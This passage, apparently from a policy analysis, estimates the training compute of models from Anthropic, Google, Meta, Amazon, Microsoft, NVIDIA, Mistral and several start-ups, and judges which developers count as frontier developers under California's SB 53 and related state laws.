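Whether Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 exceed the threshold is undetermined. Nesov takes Opus 5.5's pre-training loss as a sign that Anthropic used new, more efficient methods, and guesses that Opus 5 was an earlier stage of the same training run. If so, Opus 5 could have used less compute than Opus 4.8 despite being a better model. He thinks Opus 5.5 is probably over the threshold but gives no compute estimate, and more efficient methods could also have kept it under.

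### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic's largest models belong to a tier above Opus. The first, Claude Mythos Preview, appeared in April 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that leaked information described it as part of a new class of models, larger and smarter than Opus, but the analysis found no reliable compute estimates for recent models. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came later. Anthropic's system card for the pair, *Claude Fable 5*, applies some Mythos 5 test results to Fable 5 "by extension", which suggests that the two models share most or all of their training.

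Nesov's estimate for Mythos 5, before the disclosure, was about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, 13 times the threshold. It is one analyst's inference from industry-wide figures, and no statement by Anthropic about the training run supports it. The same calculation appears in *My picture of the present in AI*, applied to both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It assumes that:

- each leading company had 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing in late 2025 and used 300 megawatts of it for one pre-training run;
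- 300 megawatts powers about 200,000 H100s, or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips;
- the run lasted three months at 40 per cent utilisation, in 8-bit arithmetic.

The result depends heavily on the number of chips and the number format. These are the totals for a 90-day run at 40 per cent utilisation:

| H100s | In 16-bit arithmetic | In 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 7.8 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
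| 50,000 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 6.2 × 10^26 |
| 200,000 | 6.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^27 |

A three-month training run in 16-bit arithmetic stays under the threshold if it uses fewer than about 32,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 was 37 times that size.

In his December reply, Nesov used a much lower working figure for Fable 5, 3 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. The model's price is consistent with this figure but does not confirm it. Fable 5 costs about twice as much to run as Opus 5, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. If Fable 5 has twice the 450 billion active parameters that Nesov now attributes to the Opus 4 series, and Anthropic still used 60 training tokens per active parameter, then both parameters and data double, and training compute quadruples from 7.3 × 10^25 to 2.9 × 10^26 operations.

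Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are probably above the threshold, as is Fable 5.2, which Nesov guesses is Fable 5 with further training. Nesov's estimates for this tier range from 3 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27. His estimates for the Opus series were about four times too high, and an error of that size would put the lower figure at 7.5 × 10^25, below the threshold. But Anthropic's wording implies that some 2026 Claude models exceed it, and the largest are the most likely to.

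The word "most" is some evidence against this reading, because Nesov's estimates split the models almost evenly. He places Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and possibly Opus 5 under the threshold, and the Mythos and Fable models and probably Opus 5.5 over it. Anthropic may have included smaller models in its count or treated Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as one model, but one of the models Nesov places over the threshold may also be under it.

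| Model | Released | Training compute | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | About 1.6 × 10^25 | Probably below |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 from test scores; 2 to 3 × 10^25 from cost | Probably below |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 3.4 × 10^25; under 10^26 according to Anthropic | Probably below |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | About 5 × 10^25 | Probably below |
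| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Undetermined |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 | November 2025 to 2026 | About 7 × 10^25, fitted to Anthropic's statement | Probably below |
| Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | 2026 | No estimate | Undetermined |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 2026 | 3 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 | Probably above |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | No estimate; over if built on Fable 5 | Probably above |

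Anthropic has put off its next large pre-training run until January 2027, and Nesov guesses that it will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. If Anthropic starts a run near that size, it will be a frontier developer in all three states from that day, whether or not Mythos and Fable exceeded the threshold.

### Revenue and the securities filing

Anthropic passes the $500 million revenue test. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than 33 times the annual threshold.

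Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies submit before selling shares to the public, on 26 October. Press accounts of it focus on future spending. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) highlights $441 billion of commitments, Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gives the higher figure in its title, and Mowshowitz puts the compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. These sums cover years of computing for every purpose, including running models for customers, so the size of any one training run cannot be inferred from them.

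Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes Anthropic telling investors in the filing that the measures it advocates, if governments adopt them, "would apply to us". This admission concerns future rules, such as a threshold of 10^25, and does not settle the company's status under the existing ones. Anthropic also warned that regulators have used its disclosures as grounds for scrutinizing it more closely than less open competitors, which gives every developer a reason to keep its training compute private.

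### What Anthropic's acceptance of SB 53 proves

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote of "frontier AI developers like ourselves" and said that the framework would serve as its compliance document for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. It referred to "our frontier models" without naming any or giving compute figures. Anthropic later listed New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice among the requirements that the framework helps it meet.

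As with xAI and OpenAI, this is good evidence that Anthropic believed it was a large frontier developer at the end of 2025. It is slightly weaker evidence than the same statement from a reluctant company would be. Anthropic had endorsed the bill that September and had maintained a public, voluntary safety policy since 2023, so complying took little extra effort even if its legal status was in doubt.

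The acceptance does not show which model made Anthropic a frontier developer. It could have been Opus 4, if that model was over the threshold. But in California, a training run that had only begun would also have been enough, and Anthropic had probably started pre-training Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, by December 2025. Since either model would explain the framework, the framework is not evidence that Opus 4 exceeded the threshold.

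System cards also don't reliably show whether a model exceeds the threshold. Anthropic publishes one when it launches a new model, as it did before SB 53 existed. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the law required no transparency report for them.

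## Google and Meta: Gemini, Llama and Muse

Google and Meta both pass the $500 million revenue test. Meta's advertising business alone brings in over $200 billion a year, and Google's is about the same size, according to Epoch AI. Each firm's coverage therefore depends only on whether it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations.

Google has very probably exceeded the 10^26-operation threshold with Gemini 4 Argon, the flagship model it released in October 2026. Meta published enough about its Llama models for outsiders to calculate that they fell below the threshold, so whether Meta has exceeded it depends mainly on the Muse models that followed in 2026.

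### Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 2.5

Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google's largest model of late 2023, is probably below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that it took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, half the threshold, based on its test scores and the few hardware details available. Google disclosed only that it had used "a large fleet of TPUv4 accelerators", DatacenterDynamics reported. A TPUv4, an AI chip designed by Google, does about 2.75 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly a quarter of an H100's speed, so a fleet of 75,000 would need about 160 days at 35 per cent utilisation to reach 10^26.

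Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024, is further below the threshold. Epoch AI's estimate from test scores is 1.6 × 10^25 operations. Given the usual errors of that method, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that the true figure is over 10^26.

Epoch AI gives no specific estimate of the training compute for Gemini 2.0 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. It judges only that training each took more than 10^25 operations, because Google had plenty of chips and the models were at least as capable as Gemini 1.5 Pro. Estimating compute from test scores would give too high a figure for both, since Gemini 2.0 Pro benefited from later efficiency gains and Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model.

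If Google needed only a third as much computing for Gemini 2.0 Pro as earlier developers had needed for the same score, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would score like an older one trained with 1.5 × 10^26. The method would then wrongly place it above the 10^26 threshold.

A total "over 10^25" could be anywhere from about a tenth of the threshold to several times it. Epoch AI has described Grok 3 as the first model in its data to pass 10^26, but that count includes only models with a compute estimate, so it does not rule out that Gemini 2.0 Pro, released the same month, also passed it. Whether either Gemini model exceeds the threshold is undetermined.

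### Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. It ranked first of the 147 models Epoch AI was then tracking, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes it as a mixture-of-experts model trained on TPUs, but gives no figures for chips, parameters, tokens or operations.

Google states in the model card that Gemini 3 Pro "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". Its total compute must therefore come from its own training, as with GPT-6 Astra. The card also gives a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, which suggests that Google did most of the training between then and the autumn.

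Google DeepMind, the division that makes Gemini, had an estimated 420,000 H100-equivalents at the start of that year and 1.58 million at the end. If the fleet grew at a constant percentage rate, it had about 815,000 by mid-year. A tenth of those would have reached 10^26 operations in about 41 days, and Google had time for a run several times that long.

*The Memo* (2025), the newsletter of LifeArchitect.ai, has the only published guess about the size of Gemini 3 Pro's training data, about 100 trillion tokens. It based this on the model's price, Google's supply of chips, its number of users and comparisons with similar models. The table uses the formula based on parameters and data to show how many active parameters the model would need to reach 10^26 operations.

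| Training tokens | Pre-training alone | With 50% more for reinforcement learning | With 100% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 trillion | 556 billion | 370 billion | 278 billion |
| 60 trillion | 278 billion | 185 billion | 139 billion |
| 100 trillion | 167 billion | 111 billion | 83 billion |

Gemini 3 Pro seems somewhat more likely than not to exceed the threshold, but the evidence is too thin to be sure. If the newsletter's token figure is right, even a medium-sized model would be close to the threshold or over it. But that figure is one commentator's guess, and similar guesses about Anthropic's models turned out to be too high. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in the same month as Gemini 3 Pro, probably took less than 10^26 operations to train.

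Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls it "the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series". If Google made it by training Gemini 3 Pro further, its compute total under the state laws is higher than Gemini 3 Pro's.

Google also sells a cheaper line called Flash. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), that model "is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash", so its compute total under the state laws includes the earlier model's training. Gemini 3.6 Flash costs $1.50 per million input tokens, less than a third of GPT-5.5's price, which suggests a smaller model. But without a compute estimate for Gemini 3.5 Flash, it is unclear whether that model or those built on it exceed the threshold.

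### What Google's chips can and cannot show

Google can afford a training run of 10^26 operations more easily than most competitors because it uses its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI suggests that computing costs DeepMind less than $1 per H100-equivalent hour. At 35 per cent utilisation, a run that just reached the threshold would cost Google under $80 million, about half what it would cost a company renting at $2 an hour.

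Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.76 billion in 2025 on a budget line that mostly covers shared AI research. An $80 million training run would be less than 0.5% of that. Epoch AI considers this spending weak evidence that DeepMind had about a million H100-equivalents for research and development at the end of 2025. Together, they could perform 10^26 operations in just over three days.

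It is not possible to tell from Google's chips how much computing it used for any one model, and even DeepMind's share of the chips is unclear. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's AI computing went to its cloud business in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40 per cent of it. Epoch AI finds these figures hard to reconcile because they leave little for consumer products and Google's other AI work.

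How DeepMind divides its computing among its models is even less certain, and it matters more. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists seven cards that Google published or updated between 26 August and 5 November 2026, covering audio, image and Flash models as well as Gemini 4 Argon. Google may have trained several of these at once.

### Gemini 4

In July 2026, Google wrote in *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* that it had started "our most ambitious pre-training run yet, for Gemini 4". Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google's AI model development, announced the resulting model on 30 September (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). A small group of cybersecurity partners got access first (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*), and everyone else followed on 13 October.

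The natural reading of "most ambitious" is that the run was Google's largest, though the phrase is not a measure of compute. If it was the largest, it used more compute than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and twice that model's estimated total would have been enough to cross the threshold.

Google also had far more chips by then. A 60-day run would reach 10^26 operations with about 55,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.5 per cent of DeepMind's estimated fleet at the end of 2025. A 30-day run would need 110,000, or 7 per cent. Google is unlikely to give its biggest run less than that.

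The supply of TPUs has since grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Broadcom, which builds the chips with Google, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than DeepMind's estimated fleet at the end of 2025. But some of those chips go to other companies, and many arrived too late to help train Gemini 4.

Gemini 4 Argon seems very likely to exceed the threshold. This judgment is based on Google's description of the training run and its supply of chips. The size of the cluster is not known, whereas OpenAI reported 100,000 chips for GPT-6 Astra.

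| Model | Released | Training compute | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Announced December 2023 | About 5 × 10^25 | Probably below |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | About 1.6 × 10^25 from test scores | Probably below |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Over 10^25; no closer estimate | Undetermined |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | No estimate; over if it had 100 trillion tokens and 167 billion active parameters | Undetermined |
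| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | No estimate; more than Gemini 3 Pro if built on it | Undetermined |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | In testing with partners, July 2026 | No estimate | Undetermined |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash | 2026 | No estimate | Undetermined |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | No estimate; over if a 60-day run used 55,000 H100-equivalents | Probably above |

If Google intended the Gemini 4 training run to pass 10^26 operations, it qualified as a frontier developer in California on the day the run began, in July 2026 at the latest. Whether it qualified earlier depends on Gemini 3 Pro and the other models whose status is undetermined.

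### Google's safety framework and model cards

Google has not accepted SB 53 as openly as OpenAI and Anthropic have. It published version 3.1 of its safety policy, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), on 17 April 2026, three and a half months after the law took effect. A footnote in the policy links to Anthropic's SB 53 framework as one of several documents that informed it.

In the framework, Google defines a frontier model by its abilities rather than its training compute. The model's general abilities must "near or exceed those of other Google models". The framework could therefore cover an efficient model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and leave out an older one above that level. Outsiders cannot use it to tell which Gemini models exceed the legal threshold.

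A staff member at GovAI, an AI policy research centre, notes in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that Google, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, does not appear to have a separate document for legal compliance. The writer tentatively welcomes this because GovAI had argued that separate documents were unnecessary.

The changes in version 3.1 fit the law's requirements. A large frontier developer must describe its governance and how it reduces risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Google added a governance section and a fuller account of its risk management. It also now checks whether a new version of a model is a "substantial modification", a term close to the wording that triggers a new transparency report in California.

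European rules could also explain these changes. The European Union's code of practice calls for companies to assign responsibility for risk at every level, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). The updated framework is therefore only weak evidence that Google considers itself covered by California's law.

Lists of covered companies in the commentary on SB 53 are no more reliable. Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta. In the same article, it states that no current model meets the threshold, which it puts "several orders of magnitude above" existing training runs. Both claims could be true only if the companies had all started much larger runs. The second is wrong regardless, because Grok 3 had already passed 10^26 operations.

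Google's model cards are its nearest equivalent to transparency reports. The card for Gemini 3 Pro, published six weeks before SB 53 took effect, included much of what the law requires, such as the release date, intended uses, restrictions and a summary of risk tests. It did not list the supported languages or give a way to contact Google.

Google's list of model cards gives the Gemini 4 Argon card a date of 13 October 2026, the day of the model's general release. If giving the model to cybersecurity partners on 30 September counted as deploying it, Google owed a transparency report then. That date is when the card was last updated, so Google may have published an earlier version in time.

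### Llama

Meta has disclosed far more about Llama than Google has about Gemini. Epoch AI estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, based on its parameters and training data. With all 405 billion parameters active, that corresponds to about 15.6 trillion training tokens.

The figure of 3.8 × 10^25 operations is also plausible given the hardware. Meta trained the model on 16,000 H100s, which at 35 per cent utilisation would take about 79 days to do that many operations and about 207 days to reach 10^26. To make up the difference, post-training would have needed 1.6 times as much computing as pre-training. Developers at the time typically used about a hundredth as much for post-training as for pre-training.

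Llama 4 Behemoth came closer, at an estimated 5.2 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI again based its estimate on parameters and data, but it calls this one preliminary because Meta was still training the model at the time. Behemoth and Llama 3.1 405B are the only Llama models on Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so no Llama model with a published estimate has reached the 10^26 threshold.

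Behemoth also shows that a developer's chip capacity can be a misleading guide to training compute. In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said it would use them to train frontier models. An outsider who assumed a 60-day run on the whole cluster at 35 per cent utilisation would have estimated 1.8 × 10^26 operations, well over the threshold and about 3.5 times Epoch AI's figure. Meta actually trained Behemoth on 32,000 H100s.

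### An unreleased run and the California law

Meta never released Behemoth, but an unreleased or unfinished model can still make its developer a frontier developer in California. Behemoth's effect on Meta's status depends on what Meta did, or planned to do, after the 5.2 × 10^25 operations in the estimate:

- If Meta stopped near that figure and never planned to go much further, Behemoth does not count.
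- If Meta planned to pass 10^26 operations but gave up early, it became a frontier developer in California when the run began.
- If Meta passed 10^26 and then shelved the model, it is a frontier developer because it has trained a frontier model.

Meta could have crossed the threshold by running the same 32,000 H100s for about 50 more days at 35 per cent utilisation. It could also have done so by using nearly as much computing for reinforcement learning as the estimated amount for pre-training. There is no public evidence that Meta did either, so Behemoth is probably below the threshold. However, Meta's intentions also matter, and they would be recorded only in its internal plans.

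Even if Behemoth were a frontier model, Meta would not have to publish a transparency report for it unless it released the model. Meta would still have to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any risk assessments of the model's internal use, according to the official digest of SB 53, reproduced by CalMatters. Using the model to write training data for other models would probably count as internal use.

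Legislators made those summaries confidential and removed from the bill a requirement that companies publish their assessments of models they use internally, according to a California Assembly analysis. A company could therefore be a frontier developer because of a model the public knows nothing about.

### Muse

Meta reorganised its AI work in 2025 under Meta Superintelligence Labs and released the first Muse models in 2026. There is no public estimate of their training compute, so the best evidence is the number of chips Meta had.

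Meta used 32,000 chips for Behemoth, about 13 per cent of its AI division's estimated fleet of 248,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. By the end of 2025 the fleet was four times as large, at about 996,000. Behemoth's 5.2 × 10^25 operations would have taken 54 days at 35 per cent utilisation. If Meta had trained a Muse model for the same time, at the same utilisation, on 13 per cent of the larger fleet, the total would be about 2.1 × 10^26 operations, or 1.3 × 10^26 if the fleet was at the low end of Epoch AI's range. With the same training time and utilisation, the model would stay under the 10^26 threshold if it used less than about 6 per cent of the 996,000 chips.

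Meta also had strong reasons to train larger models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the new division "industry-leading levels of compute". Meta spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the head of the data company Scale AI. In October 2025 it signed $40 billion of contracts to rent computing, but Epoch AI thinks little of Meta's rented capacity was running before 2026.

But Behemoth is a poor guide to Muse, because Meta may have decided that a smaller, more efficient model was a better use of its chips, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5. It is therefore undetermined whether any particular Muse model exceeds the threshold. Meta itself is more likely than not a frontier developer, since one qualifying Muse model would be enough, including one it has only begun to train.

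| Model | Released | Training compute | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Probably below |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Never released | 5.2 × 10^25 while still in training | Probably below |
| Muse Spark and later Muse models | 2026 | No estimate; about 2 × 10^26 if scaled up from Behemoth | Undetermined |

Meta's safety documents do little to show whether SB 53 covers the company. Meta had a voluntary policy, version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, in July 2025, more than five months before SB 53 took effect. By July 2026 it had published a fuller one. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) groups this newer policy with updates that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI made as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Because Meta already had a framework before the law took effect, its update is weaker evidence of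 coverage than OpenAI's statement that its framework fulfils SB 53.

Meta has also published the Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report, which covers a single model. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* analyses it alongside system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic and Google's documents for Gemini 3 Pro. None of these documents is evidence that training the model it covers took more than 10^26 operations.

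## Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and smaller Western developers

Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA can each easily afford a training run of 10^26 operations, which costs roughly $160 million at rental prices. Each also earns far more than $500 million a year, so any of them would become a large frontier developer as soon as it crossed the threshold. There is no good public evidence that any of them has crossed it. Microsoft and NVIDIA have disclosed enough about their newest models for outsiders to calculate that pre-training used less than a tenth of the threshold in both cases. Amazon has disclosed less about its models.

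The chips these firms own are a poor guide to what they have trained, because Microsoft and Amazon rent many of theirs to other developers and NVIDIA sells most of what it makes. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 in a Microsoft data centre, but this does not appear to make Microsoft a frontier developer, because the laws cover whoever trains a model.

### NVIDIA

NVIDIA's Nemotron models are the best documented of the group because the company releases their parameters and much of their training data. Epoch AI estimates that training Nemotron-4 340B, released in 2024, took 1.8 × 10^25 operations, or 18% of the threshold. It grades the estimate "High-precision" because it knew the parameter count and the size of the data set.

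Nemotron 3 Ultra, from June 2026, took about a third as much computing to pre-train. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token, and was pre-trained on 20 trillion tokens. The formula based on parameters and data gives 6 × (5.5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13), or 6.6 × 10^24, operations. A model of this design would need about 300 trillion tokens of pre-training to reach 10^26 operations.

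Post-training adds to that total, but it would have to use 14 times as much computing as pre-training to bring the total to 10^26 operations. As part of post-training, NVIDIA trained more than ten specialised "teacher" models and then had Nemotron 3 Ultra learn from them. The laws do not make clear whether the teachers' training counts. Even if NVIDIA had used as much computing on each of a dozen teachers as on the whole of pre-training, which is very unlikely, the total would be 8.6 × 10^25 operations.

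NVIDIA did most of the pre-training in a 4-bit number format, and its recent chips can do about four times as many 4-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. An estimate of total operations based on the chips used could therefore be up to four times too low if it assumed 16-bit arithmetic. The formula based on parameters and data avoids this problem because it does not depend on the number format.

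The next family is Nemotron 4, a name easily confused with that of the 2024 model. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) cites a report that the largest version would have at least 1 trillion parameters and that NVIDIA had not finished its final training as of August. On 1 December, NVIDIA (2026) announced that a smaller version, Nemotron 4 Super, would come first, in early 2027.

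If the largest Nemotron 4 uses a tenth of its parameters for each token, as Nemotron 3 Ultra does, it will have about 100 billion active parameters. Training it on 40 trillion tokens, twice as many as Ultra was trained on, would take 2.4 × 10^25 operations. The model is probably below the 10^26 threshold, but NVIDIA says the Nemotron 4 family has a new architecture, so the share of active parameters may change.

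### Microsoft

Microsoft said it had trained MAI-1-preview, a model it released for testing in August 2025, on about 15,000 H100s (Dataconomy, 2025). A cluster of that size would need 220 days to reach 10^26 operations at 35 per cent utilisation, 257 days at 30 per cent and 154 days at 50 per cent.

A 220-day run is long but possible, since Epoch AI thinks runs stop making economic sense only after about nine months. The chip count alone therefore does not settle whether the run crossed the threshold. But the GPT-4 run reportedly lasted 90 to 100 days, and Epoch AI estimates 90 to 165 days for GPT-4.5. At 35 per cent utilisation, Microsoft's cluster would have done 4.1 × 10^25 operations in 90 days and 7.5 × 10^25 in 165.

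Dataconomy mentions a cluster of newer GB200 chips alongside the H100s but does not give its size. If Microsoft also used 6,000 of those for the whole run, the computing power would double and the time needed to reach the threshold would fall to 110 days. MAI-1-preview is probably below the threshold, but this is less certain than for the other Microsoft model.

Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, from June 2026, has 1 trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active, and was trained from scratch without distilling other firms' models, according to Microsoft AI (2026). Microsoft pre-trained the base model on 30 trillion tokens, then on about 3.5 trillion more with a larger share of science, mathematics and code. Based on the active parameters, that comes to 7.0 × 10^24 operations. Counting all 1 trillion parameters would wrongly put the model at twice the threshold.

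The hardware method would not have helped much here. Microsoft used 8,192 GB200s for most of the run, but Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card* does not give the training time. Microsoft also did a lot of reinforcement learning. For that to take the total past 10^26, the model would have had to generate and learn from more than 300 trillion tokens, about ten times as many as it saw in pre-training. MAI-Thinking-1 is therefore probably below the threshold too.

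### Amazon

The most detailed public account of an Amazon training run is a talk given in early 2024 by James Hamilton, a senior engineer at the company. The run, which he called one generation old, trained a model with 200 billion parameters, all of them active, on 4 trillion tokens. It used 13,760 A100s for 48 days and cost $65 million. The formula based on parameters and data gives 4.8 × 10^24 operations. The chips could have done that at about 27 per cent utilisation, slightly below the typical range, so the hardware figures are roughly consistent with this estimate.

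Amazon later released its Nova models. Amazon (2025) introduced Nova Premier in April 2025 as its most capable model for complex tasks and as a teacher for smaller models, and the Nova 2 family followed later that year. There is no public estimate of the training compute for any Nova model. Nova Premier would have needed 21 times the compute of Hamilton's run to reach the threshold.

Epoch AI's 2025 list of models over 10^25 operations contains no Amazon model, but this is limited evidence because Epoch exhaustively reviewed the releases of only seven companies, including Microsoft and NVIDIA but not Amazon, and looked briefly at the rest. A run of 10^26 operations would have been one of the largest in the world in April 2025, so Nova Premier was more likely under the threshold than over it. Without a chip, parameter or token count, though, the status of the Nova models remains undetermined.

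Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026, is easier to judge and is probably below the threshold. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (2026). Nemotron 3 Ultra has the same number of active parameters, so Ergo would also need about 300 trillion tokens of pre-training to reach 10^26 operations. Pre-training on 30 trillion tokens would take 9.9 × 10^24 operations, and reinforcement learning would have to cover more than 200 trillion tokens to make up the rest.

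Ergo's coding score is a misleading guide to its training compute. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo scored 74.2 on DeepSWE, a coding test, against 71.2 for GPT-6 Astra, which is above the threshold, and 3.7 for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has the same number of active parameters as Ergo. Differences in training data and post-training probably explain most of the gap between Ergo and Nemotron 3 Ultra. On a test of scientific work, Ergo scored 21.3 and GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9.

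### Mistral and the start-ups

The French developer Mistral has less money than these three. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10^25 operations, based on the training cost and a cloud provider's prices, and that Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25, based on cluster details and test scores. Epoch AI labels both estimates "Low-precision", but the second would have to be nearly five times too low for the model to reach the threshold.

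Mistral has since released Mistral Large 3 and Mistral Large 4, and neither has a published estimate of training compute. NVIDIA found that the base version of Nemotron 3 Ultra was significantly more accurate than that of Mistral Large 3. This weakly suggests that Mistral Large 3's training run was not enormous, but Mistral may have trained less efficiently. Neither Mistral model can be placed above or below the threshold on this evidence.

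The published figures for the start-ups Inflection and Arcee are below the threshold. Inflection, one of the few developers to disclose such a figure, announced that Inflection-2 took 1.0 × 10^25 operations. It later said that Inflection-2.5 had used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 operations by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead recorded 1.0 × 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 was better than Inflection-2 and so had presumably used at least as much compute. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives the American developer's largest model 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens of pre-training, which works out to 1.3 × 10^24 operations, about one seventy-fifth of the threshold.

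| Model | Released | Training compute | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | Probably below |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 6.6 × 10^24 in pre-training | Probably below |
| Largest Nemotron 4 | Not yet released | About 2 × 10^25 if it has 100 billion active parameters | Probably below |
| MAI-1-preview | August 2025 | 4 to 7.5 × 10^25 for 90 to 165 days | Probably below |
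| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | 7.0 × 10^24 in pre-training | Probably below |
| Nova Premier and Nova 2 | 2025 | No estimate | Undetermined |
| Ergo | December 2026 | About 10^25 with 30 trillion tokens | Probably below |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Probably below |
| Mistral Large 3 and 4 | 2025 and 2026 | No estimate | Undetermined |
| Inflection-2 and 2.5 | 2023 and 2024 | About 10^25 | Probably below |
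| Trinity Large | 2026 | 1.3 × 10^24 in pre-training | Probably below |

A start-up with little revenue can cross the threshold by paying for the training run with investors' money. If a company raised $2 billion, spent $160 million of it on a run of 10^26 operations in 2027, and had sales of $40 million, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, because investment is not revenue. It would have the lighter duties and face no civil penalties.

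It would join the large tier in the January after its revenue passed $500 million, or sooner if a company with that much revenue took control of it. A minority stake without control would not move it into that tier. The same test applies to Mistral, whose tier would depend on its revenue in the previous year.

### Companies that build on open models

Some companies take a model that another developer has released for download and train it further. For example, the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes training NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super on about 712 million tokens of Welsh legislation, Welsh-language chat and other data. The model has 12 billion active parameters, so one pass through the data takes about 5 × 10^19 operations, or one two-millionth of the threshold.

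The company behind the coding tool Cursor is harder to classify. It also trains further on open models, but it has access to some of the chips at xAI's Colossus 2, so it could do far more training. If such a company added 5 × 10^25 operations to a base model that another developer had built with 7 × 10^25, the model's total would be 1.2 × 10^26, but neither company would have used 10^26 operations. The California and New York laws therefore seem to leave both companies out, but Illinois's looser wording would give a regulator more room to argue that the second company had trained a frontier model.

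### Why a published safety policy proves little

A published policy on frontier AI safety does not show that a company has crossed the threshold, which has to be calculated from the computation used in training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with such policies as of December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere.

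Only the first five have, or more likely than not have, a model over the threshold. The last four are Magic, a coding start-up; Naver, a South Korean internet company; G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group; and Cohere, a Canadian developer of models for businesses. None of them appears on Epoch AI's 2025 list, which starts at a tenth of the threshold.

The companies had another reason to write these safety policies. The first appeared in September 2023, two years before California passed SB 53. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, regardless of the size of the models they had trained, and four more joined later. Amazon says its framework is consistent with its endorsement of the Seoul commitments. In its policy, Magic promised to develop tests before releasing frontier coding models.

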